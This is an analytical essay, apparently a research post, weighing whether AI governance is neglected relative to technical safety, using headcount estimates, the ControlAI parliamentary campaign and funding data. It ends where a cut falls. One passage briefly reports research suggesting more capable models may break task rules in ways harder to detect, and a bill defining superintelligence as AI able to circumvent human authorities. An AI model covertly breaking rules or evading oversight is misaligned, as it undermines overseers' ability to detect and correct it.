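Todd (2021), in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, judged policy work to be as important as technical work but "more neglected". He estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 researchers worked full-time on the technical side, against a handful on strategy or long-term policy. If a handful means five, the technical field was four to ten times as large. If returns were also logarithmic and the two fields equally important and tractable, an extra person would have done four to ten times as much good in governance as in technical work.

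The count was loose, though. GovAI alone had a core team of nine researchers in 2020, plus 21 affiliates and collaborators. Technical researchers outnumbered the core team by between two and six to one, but were about as numerous as all 30 people combined. Many affiliates presumably worked on governance only part of the time, so the first ratio is probably closer to the truth, but a multiplier of ten requires a very strict definition of who works on governance. Todd did use a strict definition, which excluded nearer-term policy, such as rules for self-driving cars, on which he said a significant amount of work was already under way.

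### The 2024 ranking

The most prominent endorsement of governance came three years later and relied less on the claim that it was neglected. In *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), 80,000 Hours announced that AI governance and policy had moved from second to first among its recommended career paths, swapping places with technical safety research.

80,000 Hours gave nine reasons. One was that governance was still less developed than technical work. Another was that industry had begun to push back against regulation, so advocacy plausibly needed more people.

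Most of the other reasons concern importance or tractability. Governments seemed more ready to act than they had a few years before. Good governance would reduce several risks besides misaligned AI, including catastrophic misuse and stable totalitarianism. It might also give technical researchers more time and make sure companies used their results consistently. 80,000 Hours also knew of many people with technical track records who had chosen governance because they expected to make a bigger difference there. Their choices are evidence of where skilled people see opportunities, but not of how many such people the field needs.

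One of the nine reasons was that 80,000 Hours was seeing a particularly large increase in governance jobs, which suggests that neglect was shrinking. More jobs make it easier for a newcomer to be useful, but they are also a sign that money and employers are arriving. The ranking rested mostly on grounds other than neglect, so it doesn't prove that governance was neglected. 80,000 Hours added that technical research would "easily be many people's best option" if it suited them.

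### Why did the gap open?

Dafoe's 2018 agenda attributed the neglect of governance partly to its benefits going to other countries and later generations. Technical safety has the same disadvantage, so the gap between the fields must have another cause that holds governance back more.

One possible reason is that companies will pay for technical work. Todd mentions that many AI companies and top academic centres had begun to hire technical safety researchers. He doesn't give their motives, but a company can sell a model that reliably does what users ask, whereas it makes no money from a duty to submit to audits. The difference is one of degree, since companies also hire policy staff. In 2017, the vacancy that came to Brundage's mind as most worth filling was for a policy researcher at DeepMind.

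Another proposed cause is the early community's background in computer science and mathematics. This is plausible, but it rests more on impressions than on any count of early members' backgrounds.

Dafoe's 2020 essay suggests a related explanation, based on how people picture the danger rather than on what they studied. He thought people focused on existential risk often gave priority to a scenario in which a single machine vastly outwits humanity. Someone with that scenario in mind will concentrate on the few groups likely to build such a machine and on how to make it safe. Dafoe contrasted this with a scenario in which many less impressive systems upset the military balance, make surveillance cheaper or push down wages. No laboratory can fix those problems by improving its own model, so they require economists, lawyers and diplomats.

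Technical safety also had a head start. In 2017 Brundage said AI policy was roughly where safety had been a few years earlier. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had given safety researchers a shared reference and vocabulary, and concrete research agendas had followed. Policy people had principles but nothing "super actionable", and some of their thinking was in internal Google Docs that outsiders couldn't read. If this head start was the main cause, the gap should narrow by itself as AI policy matures.

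Finally, many people thought that working on policy was hopeless or dangerous. Wiblin asked Brundage whether bad regulation or the wrong kind of attention might do harm. Brundage called the concern reasonable but said that not acting was also risky. Todd advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning about the issues and meeting people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", because it was easy to make things worse by accident. A community that follows this advice will have few people advocating for specific policies.

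The cause of the gap matters to a newcomer. If the gap exists because of who happened to arrive first, or because companies pay for what they can sell, then people probably passed over good opportunities in governance. But there may not have been many good opportunities if the cause is that policy work rarely succeeds.

### ControlAI in Parliament

Some evidence on that last possibility comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2024 it began approaching British parliamentarians, mostly by writing to them cold. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture said in an interview that ControlAI's early results were 60 meetings and the signatures of 20 of the politicians on a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Supporters of more outreach took this as evidence that pessimists about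 governance had badly misjudged the odds of success.

García Martínez, one of the campaign's policy advisers, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. At the outset, people told the team that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers in Westminster and the devolved legislatures, and one in three of those the team met had given public support. She estimates that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One believed that a company's board would stop it from building something unacceptably risky, because "that is what boards are for".

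The campaign had grown to 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza and a co-author. About 48.5% of politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after a meeting, and the equivalent of about three full-time staff did the parliamentary work. Both writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters that July.

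These figures are strong evidence against the belief that no politician would publicly associate with such a warning. They also suggest that easy opportunities remained. If ControlAI had been using them up quickly, its success rate should have fallen, but it rose from about a third to nearly a half. That comparison is rough, because the team improved its pitch over time and each politician who added their name made it less daring for the next to do so.

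It is easy to read too much into a signature, however. The first part of the statement is a report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. The second part, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, is a bold claim for a politician to endorse. In the last part, signatories ask Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP who signed was therefore asking their own party's government to keep its promise.

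The politicians also weren't a random sample, since they had agreed to a meeting, and a lawmaker who thinks the subject is silly can ignore the email. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are usually polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she looks for actions such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. A signature is one of those actions, but it doesn't commit the signatory to a vote or show which regulation they would accept when companies object.

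Other British campaigns suggest that the number of MPs who sign up is a poor guide to what a campaign achieves. As lgonza recounts, Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures for a climate law and got one in three and a half years. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, had the support of only 87 MPs but contributed to a constitutional change. The press was sympathetic, and the public already favoured a vote.

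Besides signing, some lawmakers have raised the issue in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, which 11 MPs co-sponsored. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that in September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence.

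Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq thought this one unlikely to get much further without government backing. ControlAI has shown that a few people can get a neglected subject onto a parliament's agenda, but it has not yet shown that they can get a law passed, which is part of what the pessimists doubted.

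### Why equal numbers would be the wrong target

Even if the advocates were right about all of this, parity between governance and technical safety would have no special significance, because the two kinds of work complement each other. Brundage explained that developers can agree more easily on safety measures that barely reduce performance, since each developer gives up less, and that developers who coordinate well can adopt measures that do carry a performance penalty.

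A simple model shows what this does to the case for governance. Let *p* be the chance that researchers find a safe method in time, and *a* the chance that developers adopt it if they do. The chance that both happen is

*p* × *a*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.2, so the product is 0.10. Raising *a* by 0.1 increases the product to 0.15, while raising *p* by 0.1 increases it only to 0.12. Improving adoption therefore adds two and a half times as much as an equal improvement in technical research. The original argument is strongest in cases like this, where adoption is the lower of the two numbers. If the numbers were swapped, technical research would be the better choice.

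The numbers of people matter only through how much each recruit raises *p* or *a*. Suppose *p* grows in proportion to *T*<sup>α</sup>, where *T* is the number of technical workers, and *a* in proportion to *G*<sup>β</sup>, where *G* is the number in governance. While both chances are well below one, the best way to divide a fixed workforce is

*T* / *G* = α / β

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, doubling the technical staff raises *p* by about half, while doubling the governance staff raises *a* by about 15%. The best split is then three technical staff to every one in governance. Equal numbers are best only if α and β are equal. Nobody has measured either, so a three-to-one ratio of technical to governance staff can't by itself show that governance is neglected.

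The model leaves out that governance can delay or forbid dangerous projects even without a safe method. If *p* is close to zero, the product is too, so governance looks worthless, but a ban that held would be most valuable in that case. People who expect technical research to fail therefore have a much better reason to favour governance than the model implies, and ControlAI's campaign makes the most sense from their point of view.

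Even a ban needs technical work. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities. An official enforcing the bill would have to recognise that ability before a system used it. According to Mondaq, research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that more capable models may break the rules of a task in ways that are harder to detect.

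The same difficulty arises for milder laws that require companies to test their models. In 2023, 80,000 Hours noted that the Alignment Research Center was still planning to develop ways to tell whether a model would behave as its users intended. If a legislature requires such a test before anyone has a good one, companies can pass a bad test and cite the result as evidence that their models behave as intended.

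Good tests also need rules to enforce them, because developers in Britain can decline to take them. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports a parliamentary committee's finding that developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, and that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block the ones they consider too dangerous.

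## How many people work on AI governance?

Probably several hundred people, and possibly more than a thousand, work on AI governance with catastrophic risk in mind. The latest estimate combines governance and technical work. In February 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "a few thousand people" were focusing on the most important risks from advanced AI. If that means 3,000 people, and 25% to 45% of them do non-technical work, as earlier counts suggest, then 750 to 1,350 work on governance or other non-technical problems.

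Todd says 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions), but they were unpublished when he wrote. From knowing the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misaligned AI was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. Only older and smaller counts give more detail.

### The estimates since 2022

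Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He thought about two-thirds of them did technical research, which leaves roughly 100 for governance research, policy and advocacy combined. He left out people who were still training for the work, as well as his own time spent writing about AI risk.

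Stephen McAleese published a count on the EA Forum in the same year, estimating 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. A few months later, Hilton (2023) raised his own total to 400, three quarters of them technical, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* He attributed the increase to a better estimate rather than noticeable growth in the field.

The agreement between Hilton and McAleese is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hilton's estimate is partly based on McAleese's figures. Hilton took the geometric mean of those figures, an estimate by Gavin Leech that included academics, and data from AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff.

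In September 2025 McAleese published a follow-up to his count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He measured the field's size in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time worker, or several part-time workers whose combined hours equal one full-time job.

| Date | Source | Method | Who counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Judgement, starting from the 2025 count | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI | A few thousand, with no split |
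| September 2025 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | List of organisations, with staff estimated from websites | Organisations focused on AI safety or contributing significantly to it | 620 active technical FTEs; 489 non-technical FTEs in 45 organisations |
| January 2023 | Hilton | Geometric mean of three estimates | People working directly on existential risk from AI | About 400 (90% interval 200 to 1,000), three quarters technical |
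| 2022 | McAleese's first count | List of organisations | Technical and non-technical AI safety | 300 technical, 100 non-technical |
| 2022 | Hilton | Rough estimate using AI Watch | People working directly on existential risk from AI | About 300 (90% interval about 100 to 1,500), two-thirds technical |

The rows cover different kinds of work. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also gives a figure of a few thousand, but says that some of these people work on other major risks from AI. Part of the apparent growth from 300 to a few thousand therefore comes from counting more kinds of work.

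### How McAleese counted

For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles what it finds. He then visited each organisation's website. He estimated its FTEs from the team page, LinkedIn, and what the organisation had produced and who had worked on it. He called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the fraction.

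He sorted the organisations into a technical and a non-technical list and added up each one. Some organisations do both kinds of work and appear on both lists. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has 50 technical FTEs and 25 non-technical ones.

"Non-technical" is a slightly broader category than "governance". McAleese labelled each organisation, and the rows labelled "governance" add up to 223 FTEs, with another 79 under "advocacy". Most of the rest are under "research", which includes policy researchers at Georgetown University but also 15 people at Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives out grants. The figure of 223 is too low for AI governance as a whole, since many people under the other labels work on policy. The non-technical total of 489 is a bit too high, even if every row is accurate.

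The published lists contain a few errors. The first version listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. After a reader asked about this, McAleese merged the two rows into one of 30 and lowered the active technical total from 620 to 604. The total fell by 16 instead of 20 because the original rows added up to 624, not 620. He also raised the non-technical total to 500 FTEs in 49 organisations, but the table below the revised text still has the old 45 rows, which add up to 489.

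Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is on the technical list with 5 FTEs and on the non-technical list with 20, both times for forecasting. These may be 25 different people, or the same five people may be on both lists. Double counting would have little effect on the overall ratio, which is between 1.22 and 1.25 technical workers for each non-technical one.

### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there

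The errors of judgement are larger. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical group, replied that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many others work on safety in universities and companies without using that label. The researcher also thought McAleese had missed many Chinese groups, and put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10.

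McAleese agreed that he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field. His count would miss someone who studies language models elsewhere and spends half the week on alignment.

Leaving out academics probably distorts the governance figure more than the technical one. The technical list includes a dozen active university groups listed under individual professors, with 95 FTEs in total. The non-technical list includes university institutes, but no group listed under a law professor or political scientist. Another reader pointed out that social scientists now produce a huge literature on AI governance. Most of them presumably don't work on catastrophic risk, but the count must omit some who do, because it includes only those at a few institutes.

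The list overcounts some institutes. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, 25 FTEs. A member of the centre replied that it covers a very broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the governance of highly advanced AI. The same person expected a similar overcount at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which is listed with 15 FTEs. If a quarter is right for both, the non-technical total falls by 30, to 459. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated some of these fractions.

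The biggest gap in the count is company staff. The printed non-technical list gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10 FTEs each and has no row for Anthropic, Meta or xAI. McAleese promised to add more frontier developers.

The technical list does include Anthropic, at 40 FTEs, but that may be far too low. In March 2026 Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four developers how many safety staff they had. They declined to answer, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column, reports that the firm found 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. McAleese listed 85 technical FTEs at the first three and had no entry for xAI.

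Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows, people who had taken part in schemes that pay outsiders to find bugs, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all still objected that the estimates were too low, though they gave no figures of their own. Companies accused of neglecting safety have an obvious reason to say that. But Anthropic's explanation was that safety work is spread across its main teams, and a search by job title would probably miss work organized that way.

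Another reader pointed out that in 2022 McAleese had estimated there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised his estimate for 2016 to more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, his current figure is probably also too low and should be 50 to 100% higher, which would bring the technical total to between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, but also that he had changed his method. The new count assumes that an organisation has had its present staff since it began, which inflates the early years. The reader's correction is therefore probably too big, though Glass.ai's figures alone would bring the total to about 890.

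### Did governance catch up?

McAleese's 2022 count had three technical workers for every non-technical one. The first version of his 2025 count had 1.27 (620 technical and 489 non-technical).

If the two fields are equally important and tractable, this ratio is also the advantage of joining governance under the *S*/*R* formula for marginal impact. An extra person would then have done three times as much good in governance as in technical safety in 2022, but only 27% more in 2025. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a ratio of three is worth about one point and a ratio of 1.27 about a fifth of a point, so the choice between the fields would be close in either year.

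It looks as though governance has nearly caught up. There are good reasons to doubt that it was ever so far behind.

The revised 2025 count gives an annual growth rate of about 30% for non-technical FTEs and 21% for technical ones. At those rates, 300 technical workers in 2022 would have become about 530 in 2025, which is fairly close to the 604 that McAleese found. But 100 non-technical workers would have become only 220, less than half of the 489 on his list. (The 30% is itself a loose figure, because McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, and a straight line doesn't have a constant percentage growth rate.)

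The most likely explanation is that he counted more kinds of people the second time. For example, in 2022 he settled on 5 researchers at the Leverhulme Centre, because many of its fellows also worked elsewhere, but in 2025 he gave it 25 FTEs. If a member of the Centre is right that a quarter of its work is relevant, the true figure in 2025 was about 6, which is hardly any growth from 2022.

Another way to estimate the 2022 ratio is to keep only the organisations on the 2025 lists that existed at the end of 2022. This leaves 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, a ratio of 1.31, so on a consistent list the balance barely changed in three years. Both FTE figures are too high because many organisations were smaller in 2022. GovAI, for example, has 40 FTEs on the list but had a core team of nine in 2020. For the old ratio of three to have been right, the technical organisations would have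 needed about 78% of their 2025 staff in 2022 and the non-technical ones only 34%, which is possible but would need evidence.

Hilton's three inputs point the same way. For late 2022 they gave these average estimates:

| Input | Technical | Governance | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 | 1.3 |
| Adapted from Leech, with academics | 580 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 | 81 | 3.3 |

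The ratio of three was roughly the middle of a range from 1.3 to 5.8. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and thought more work wouldn't change anyone's decision, since 300 and 400 people were both very few. That is reasonable for comparing AI with other causes, but the difference between 1.3 and 5.8 could decide whether someone chooses governance or technical safety.

### The ratio under different boundaries

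The 2025 ratio is just as sensitive to who is counted, and government staff are one example. The technical list includes 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other list includes 85 across that institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office. These staff do governance work, so anyone measuring the total effort should count them. But governments hire them, so counting them is little help in measuring how donors and volunteers who worry about AI have divided themselves between the fields.

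| Version of the count | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, first version | 620 | 489 | 1.27 |
| First version, without government bodies | 570 | 404 | 1.41 |
| Apart Research corrected | 604 | 489 | 1.24 |
| Corrected, without government bodies | 554 | 404 | 1.37 |
| Corrected, with a quarter of Leverhulme and Ada Lovelace | 604 | 459 | 1.32 |
| Corrected, with Glass.ai's figures for company safety staff | 892 | 489 | 1.82 |
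| Corrected, with only the rows labelled governance or advocacy | 604 | 302 | 2.00 |
| Corrected, with evaluators moved to governance | 504 | 589 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the 100 people who test models at METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute count as governance workers, in line with some descriptions of technical governance. Technical safety then becomes the smaller field, and under *S*/*R* an extra person does about 17% more good there than in governance. Under the same formula, an extra person does 82% more good in governance than in technical safety using Glass.ai's figures, and twice as much using the narrowest definition of governance.

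The Glass.ai row is uneven because it uses a corrected count of the companies' technical staff but an uncorrected count of their policy staff. The ratio would fall back to 1.24 only if the non-technical list were missing about 230 people. Some of them could plausibly be academics or members of company policy teams, but nobody has counted those groups.

A modest difference in importance or tractability could cancel any of these advantages. At a ratio of 1.24, governance loses its advantage if its *S* is about a fifth lower than that of technical safety. Nobody can estimate *S* for either field to within a fifth, so the 2025 headcounts give almost no reason to choose one over the other. Even at a ratio of two, governance would lose its advantage if its *S* were half that of technical safety.

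There is much stronger evidence that AI governance is a small field in absolute terms. 80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference, because they count all of an organisation's staff, including accountants and administrators, but only the specialists in AI governance. But even if the true number in AI governance is 1,350, nearly three times McAleese's figure, it is less than half the Nature Conservancy's staff.

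It is unclear how many people should work on AI governance. In 2023, a reader asked Hilton whether he would like his figure of 400 people to grow to 500 or 500,000. More than two years later, McAleese replied that a few thousand seemed to be the minimum. He had looked at projects such as the Human Genome Project, which he estimated, with ChatGPT's help, took about 3,000 researchers. This is weak evidence even for technical safety, and it is no evidence for governance, because his examples were all scientific or engineering projects. For a governance example such as the nuclear testing treaties, nobody knows how many people the negotiations took, or how many would have been enough to complete them sooner.

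### Other ways to measure the field

McAleese also counted the researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar. He found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This nearly sevenfold rise is larger than the fivefold rise in his non-technical headcount, and it doesn't rely on guesses about staff numbers.

The number of researcher profiles tagged "AI governance" depends on how researchers choose to describe themselves. Someone who has studied algorithmic bias for ten years can add the tag once the term becomes fashionable, which raises the count without anyone changing jobs. The tag also covers every kind of AI governance, so the count can't separate people working on catastrophic risk from the rest. It also misses most people who don't publish, such as campaigners, legislative staff and officials. The profiles are decent evidence that academic interest has grown quickly,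 but they don't show how much work goes into the field or how that compares with technical safety.

Shares of publications have similar faults. If governance papers became a larger share of AI safety papers, more people might be working on governance, or the same people might be publishing more, shorter papers. A lawyer who spends a year getting one clause into a bill produces no papers, so the measure would be least informative about the work closest to a decision.

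Enrolment in training programmes shows how many people are entering the field. GovAI's full-time fellowship had a record 74 people in 2025. Each fellowship lasts three months, so the 74 fellows amount to about 18 full-time workers over a year, and adding them all to a headcount would overstate the size of the field. But if most of them stay, this one programme could enlarge a field of 489 people by more than a tenth in a year. A count made from team pages in September wouldn't yet include fellows who were still looking for a job.

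AI governance doesn't look neglected in surveys of companies. *At a glance AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Casovan and Jones, 2025) reports that 77% of organisations are already working on it. In a company, however, "AI governance" often means making sure that the company's own use of AI is lawful and doesn't damage its reputation. A bank that checks its loan software for discrimination is doing useful work, and some of the skills carry over to auditing frontier developers, but the bank isn't trying to prevent a catastrophe. Citing the 77% against the claim of neglect therefore switches from the narrow field to the broad one.

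A better count is possible. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre on McAleese's non-technical list, recently measured a different workforce, the people who build AI systems in the United States. They precisely defined an AI development job, then trained a machine-learning model to recognise such jobs in postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and found about 1.6 million. Finally, they estimated the size of the workforce from a large set of employee profiles.

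Someone could do the same for AI governance. It would find people at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. Repeating it each year with the same definition would show whether the balance between governance and technical work was changing. It would still miss small nonprofits that hire through personal contacts. The model would also have to classify jobs from advertisements that often don't make clear whether an "AI governance lead" works on extinction risk or data protection.

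## How much money goes to AI governance?

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing very fast, but it is unclear how much of it reaches governance. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

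That category's name doesn't mention governance. Fieldbuilding means training people, running events and starting organisations, which can serve either field, and "security" could include some policy work. The $1 billion may include governance grants under another label, or those grants may be additional. So the roughly sixfold growth since 2024 doesn't show whether governance funding grew sixfold or hardly at all. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in their *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, that they expected their governance giving to keep growing that year, but they gave no total.

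The broadest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors choose among public proposals.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Technical work, governance and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Resilience to biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people |
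| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advice to large donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, plus other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Pooled grant rounds |
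| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Academic research on AI safety |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Small grants to people and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Individuals and new organisations |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Public proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Technical safety and governance |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

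The rows add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so the field's split between governance and technical work depends mostly on that one funder.

These figures are rough. Manifund's staff warn that many are guesses and that some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot then makes its own grants. They don't think this changes the overall picture. The $200 million for Longview comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based partly on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. It still hadn't published a list of those grants by November.

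Funders may also give less or more than they first indicated. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialised. In March 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warned in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but six months later it was on course to nearly triple.

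80,000 Hours estimated that people spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI. If this and later estimates are taken at face value, funding grew elevenfold by 2025 and 37-fold by 2026. Some of that growth must come from more thorough counting. For example, the chart in an older tally, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, covered only the main effective altruist funds and left out academic grants, individual donors and companies' own spending.

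Even so, governance almost certainly gets much more money than it used to. Unless it receives less than 2.7% of the 2026 total, it gets at least as much as the *whole* field did in 2020. If returns are logarithmic and the problem is as important and tractable as before, a 37-fold increase in funding means an extra dollar does a thirty-seventh as much good as it did in 2020. The 2020 figure is badly out of date as a guide to how far a donation would go.

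### Sorting the grants

One can try to estimate the missing split between technical and governance funding by classifying individual grants. Here, a grant counts as technical or governance only if its stated purpose falls entirely on one side. A grant is mixed if it pays for both, or for tests and data that inform policy. The fourth category is fieldbuilding.

Eleven of Coefficient's grants, most of them large, sort as follows.

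| Year | Recipient | Amount, $ million | Period | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Redwood Research | 36.0 | not stated | Technical |
| 2025 | FAR.AI, research and governance teams | 28.7 | three years | Mixed |
| 2025 | BlueDot Impact | 25.6 | three years | Fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | RAND, tests of AI systems | 10.0 | three years | Mixed |
| 2025 | FAR.AI, events and outreach | 6.7 | two years | Fieldbuilding |
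| 2025 | Oxford AI Governance Initiative | 5.4 | not stated | Governance |
| 2025 | GovAI | 3.0 | not stated | Governance |
| 2026 | Resolution | 160.0 | not stated | Technical |
| 2026 | Redwood Research | more than 70 | two years | Technical |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 68.0 | three years | Mixed |
| 2026 | Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 10.0 | not stated | Technical |

The two governance grants appear in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants from before the funder changed its name. The Oxford grant's place in the list suggests it dates from 2025. The $36 million figure for Redwood comes from Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

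The seven grants from 2025 total $115 million, of which 31% is technical, 7% is governance, and 61% is mixed or fieldbuilding. That total is only 28% of the $409 million that Manifund counts for Coefficient that year, so about 72% of the money is uncategorized.

The mixed grants are hard to divide even when their purpose is public. One pays for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs, but the funder's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, doesn't give the amount for each. The events grant in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* is meant to help build and coordinate both fields.

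Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes a grant that is harder to classify. RAND, a research institute, will use the money to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and share the findings to inform policy. The work sounds technical, but a member of Coefficient's governance team recommended the grant. Counting it as governance raises the governance share of the seven grants from 7% to 16%.

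Some organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports do several things, so *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sensibly calculates a minimum and a maximum for how much of the fund's money went to AI. The minimum, $28.2 million, includes only organisations that worked mainly or entirely on AI. The maximum, $30.6 million, adds everything given to organisations that did some AI work. Because the two figures are close, the paper uses their average.

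The same method gives governance at least $8 million and at most $79 million of the seven Coefficient grants, or between 7% and 69%. The average of those percentages is 38%, but the range is so wide that this figure means very little.

The 2026 grants look more lopsided. Of the $308 million in the table, 78% is technical, 22% is mixed and none is purely governance. But these four grants aren't a representative sample, because Coefficient named them in a post about how ambitious its AI safety grants had become. They also amount to less than a third of what it expected to commit that year.

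Sorting every grant on Coefficient's public list for 2026 wouldn't solve the problem, because the list is incomplete. By November, the two lists that Manifund uses contained about $287 million for the year, less than Coefficient said it had committed in August alone. They were missing $240 million in technical grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman. Their absence makes governance's share look larger than it is, unless large governance grants are missing too.

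### Budgets by team

According to Berger's letter, Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Subtracting those figures from the totals for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding leaves $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025 for everything else in that category. If the two sources use the same definitions, technical giving more than tripled while the rest grew by about 60%.

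The team's budget also gives a rough upper limit for governance. One of the two public lists, for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, shows $324 million in 2025. If all $157 million of technical grants are on that list, at most $167 million (52%) went to governance. The limit would be higher if some technical grants are unpublished. But it assumes that no money went to fieldbuilding or security, so the true figure was probably well below it.

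Based on public records, governance probably received less than half of Coefficient's AI money in 2025, and its share may have fallen since, given the very large technical grants of 2026. The records don't show whether the share is closer to a twentieth or a third.

Budgets by team will also become harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) explains that US AI policy is moving to Watney's new team, while Luke Muehlhauser's team keeps AI governance and international policy. Watney also oversees a fund for economic growth. Anyone adding up the governance budget next year will have to combine both teams' spending and subtract the money unrelated to AI.

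Trace, a database of grant records that Manifund launched in August 2026, could do some of the sorting because it lets users break down grants by cause. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, only 9% of the money in Trace consists of itemised grants. Most of the rest is a lump estimate, which can't be sorted by cause because the recipients are unknown.

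### Funders with a governance focus

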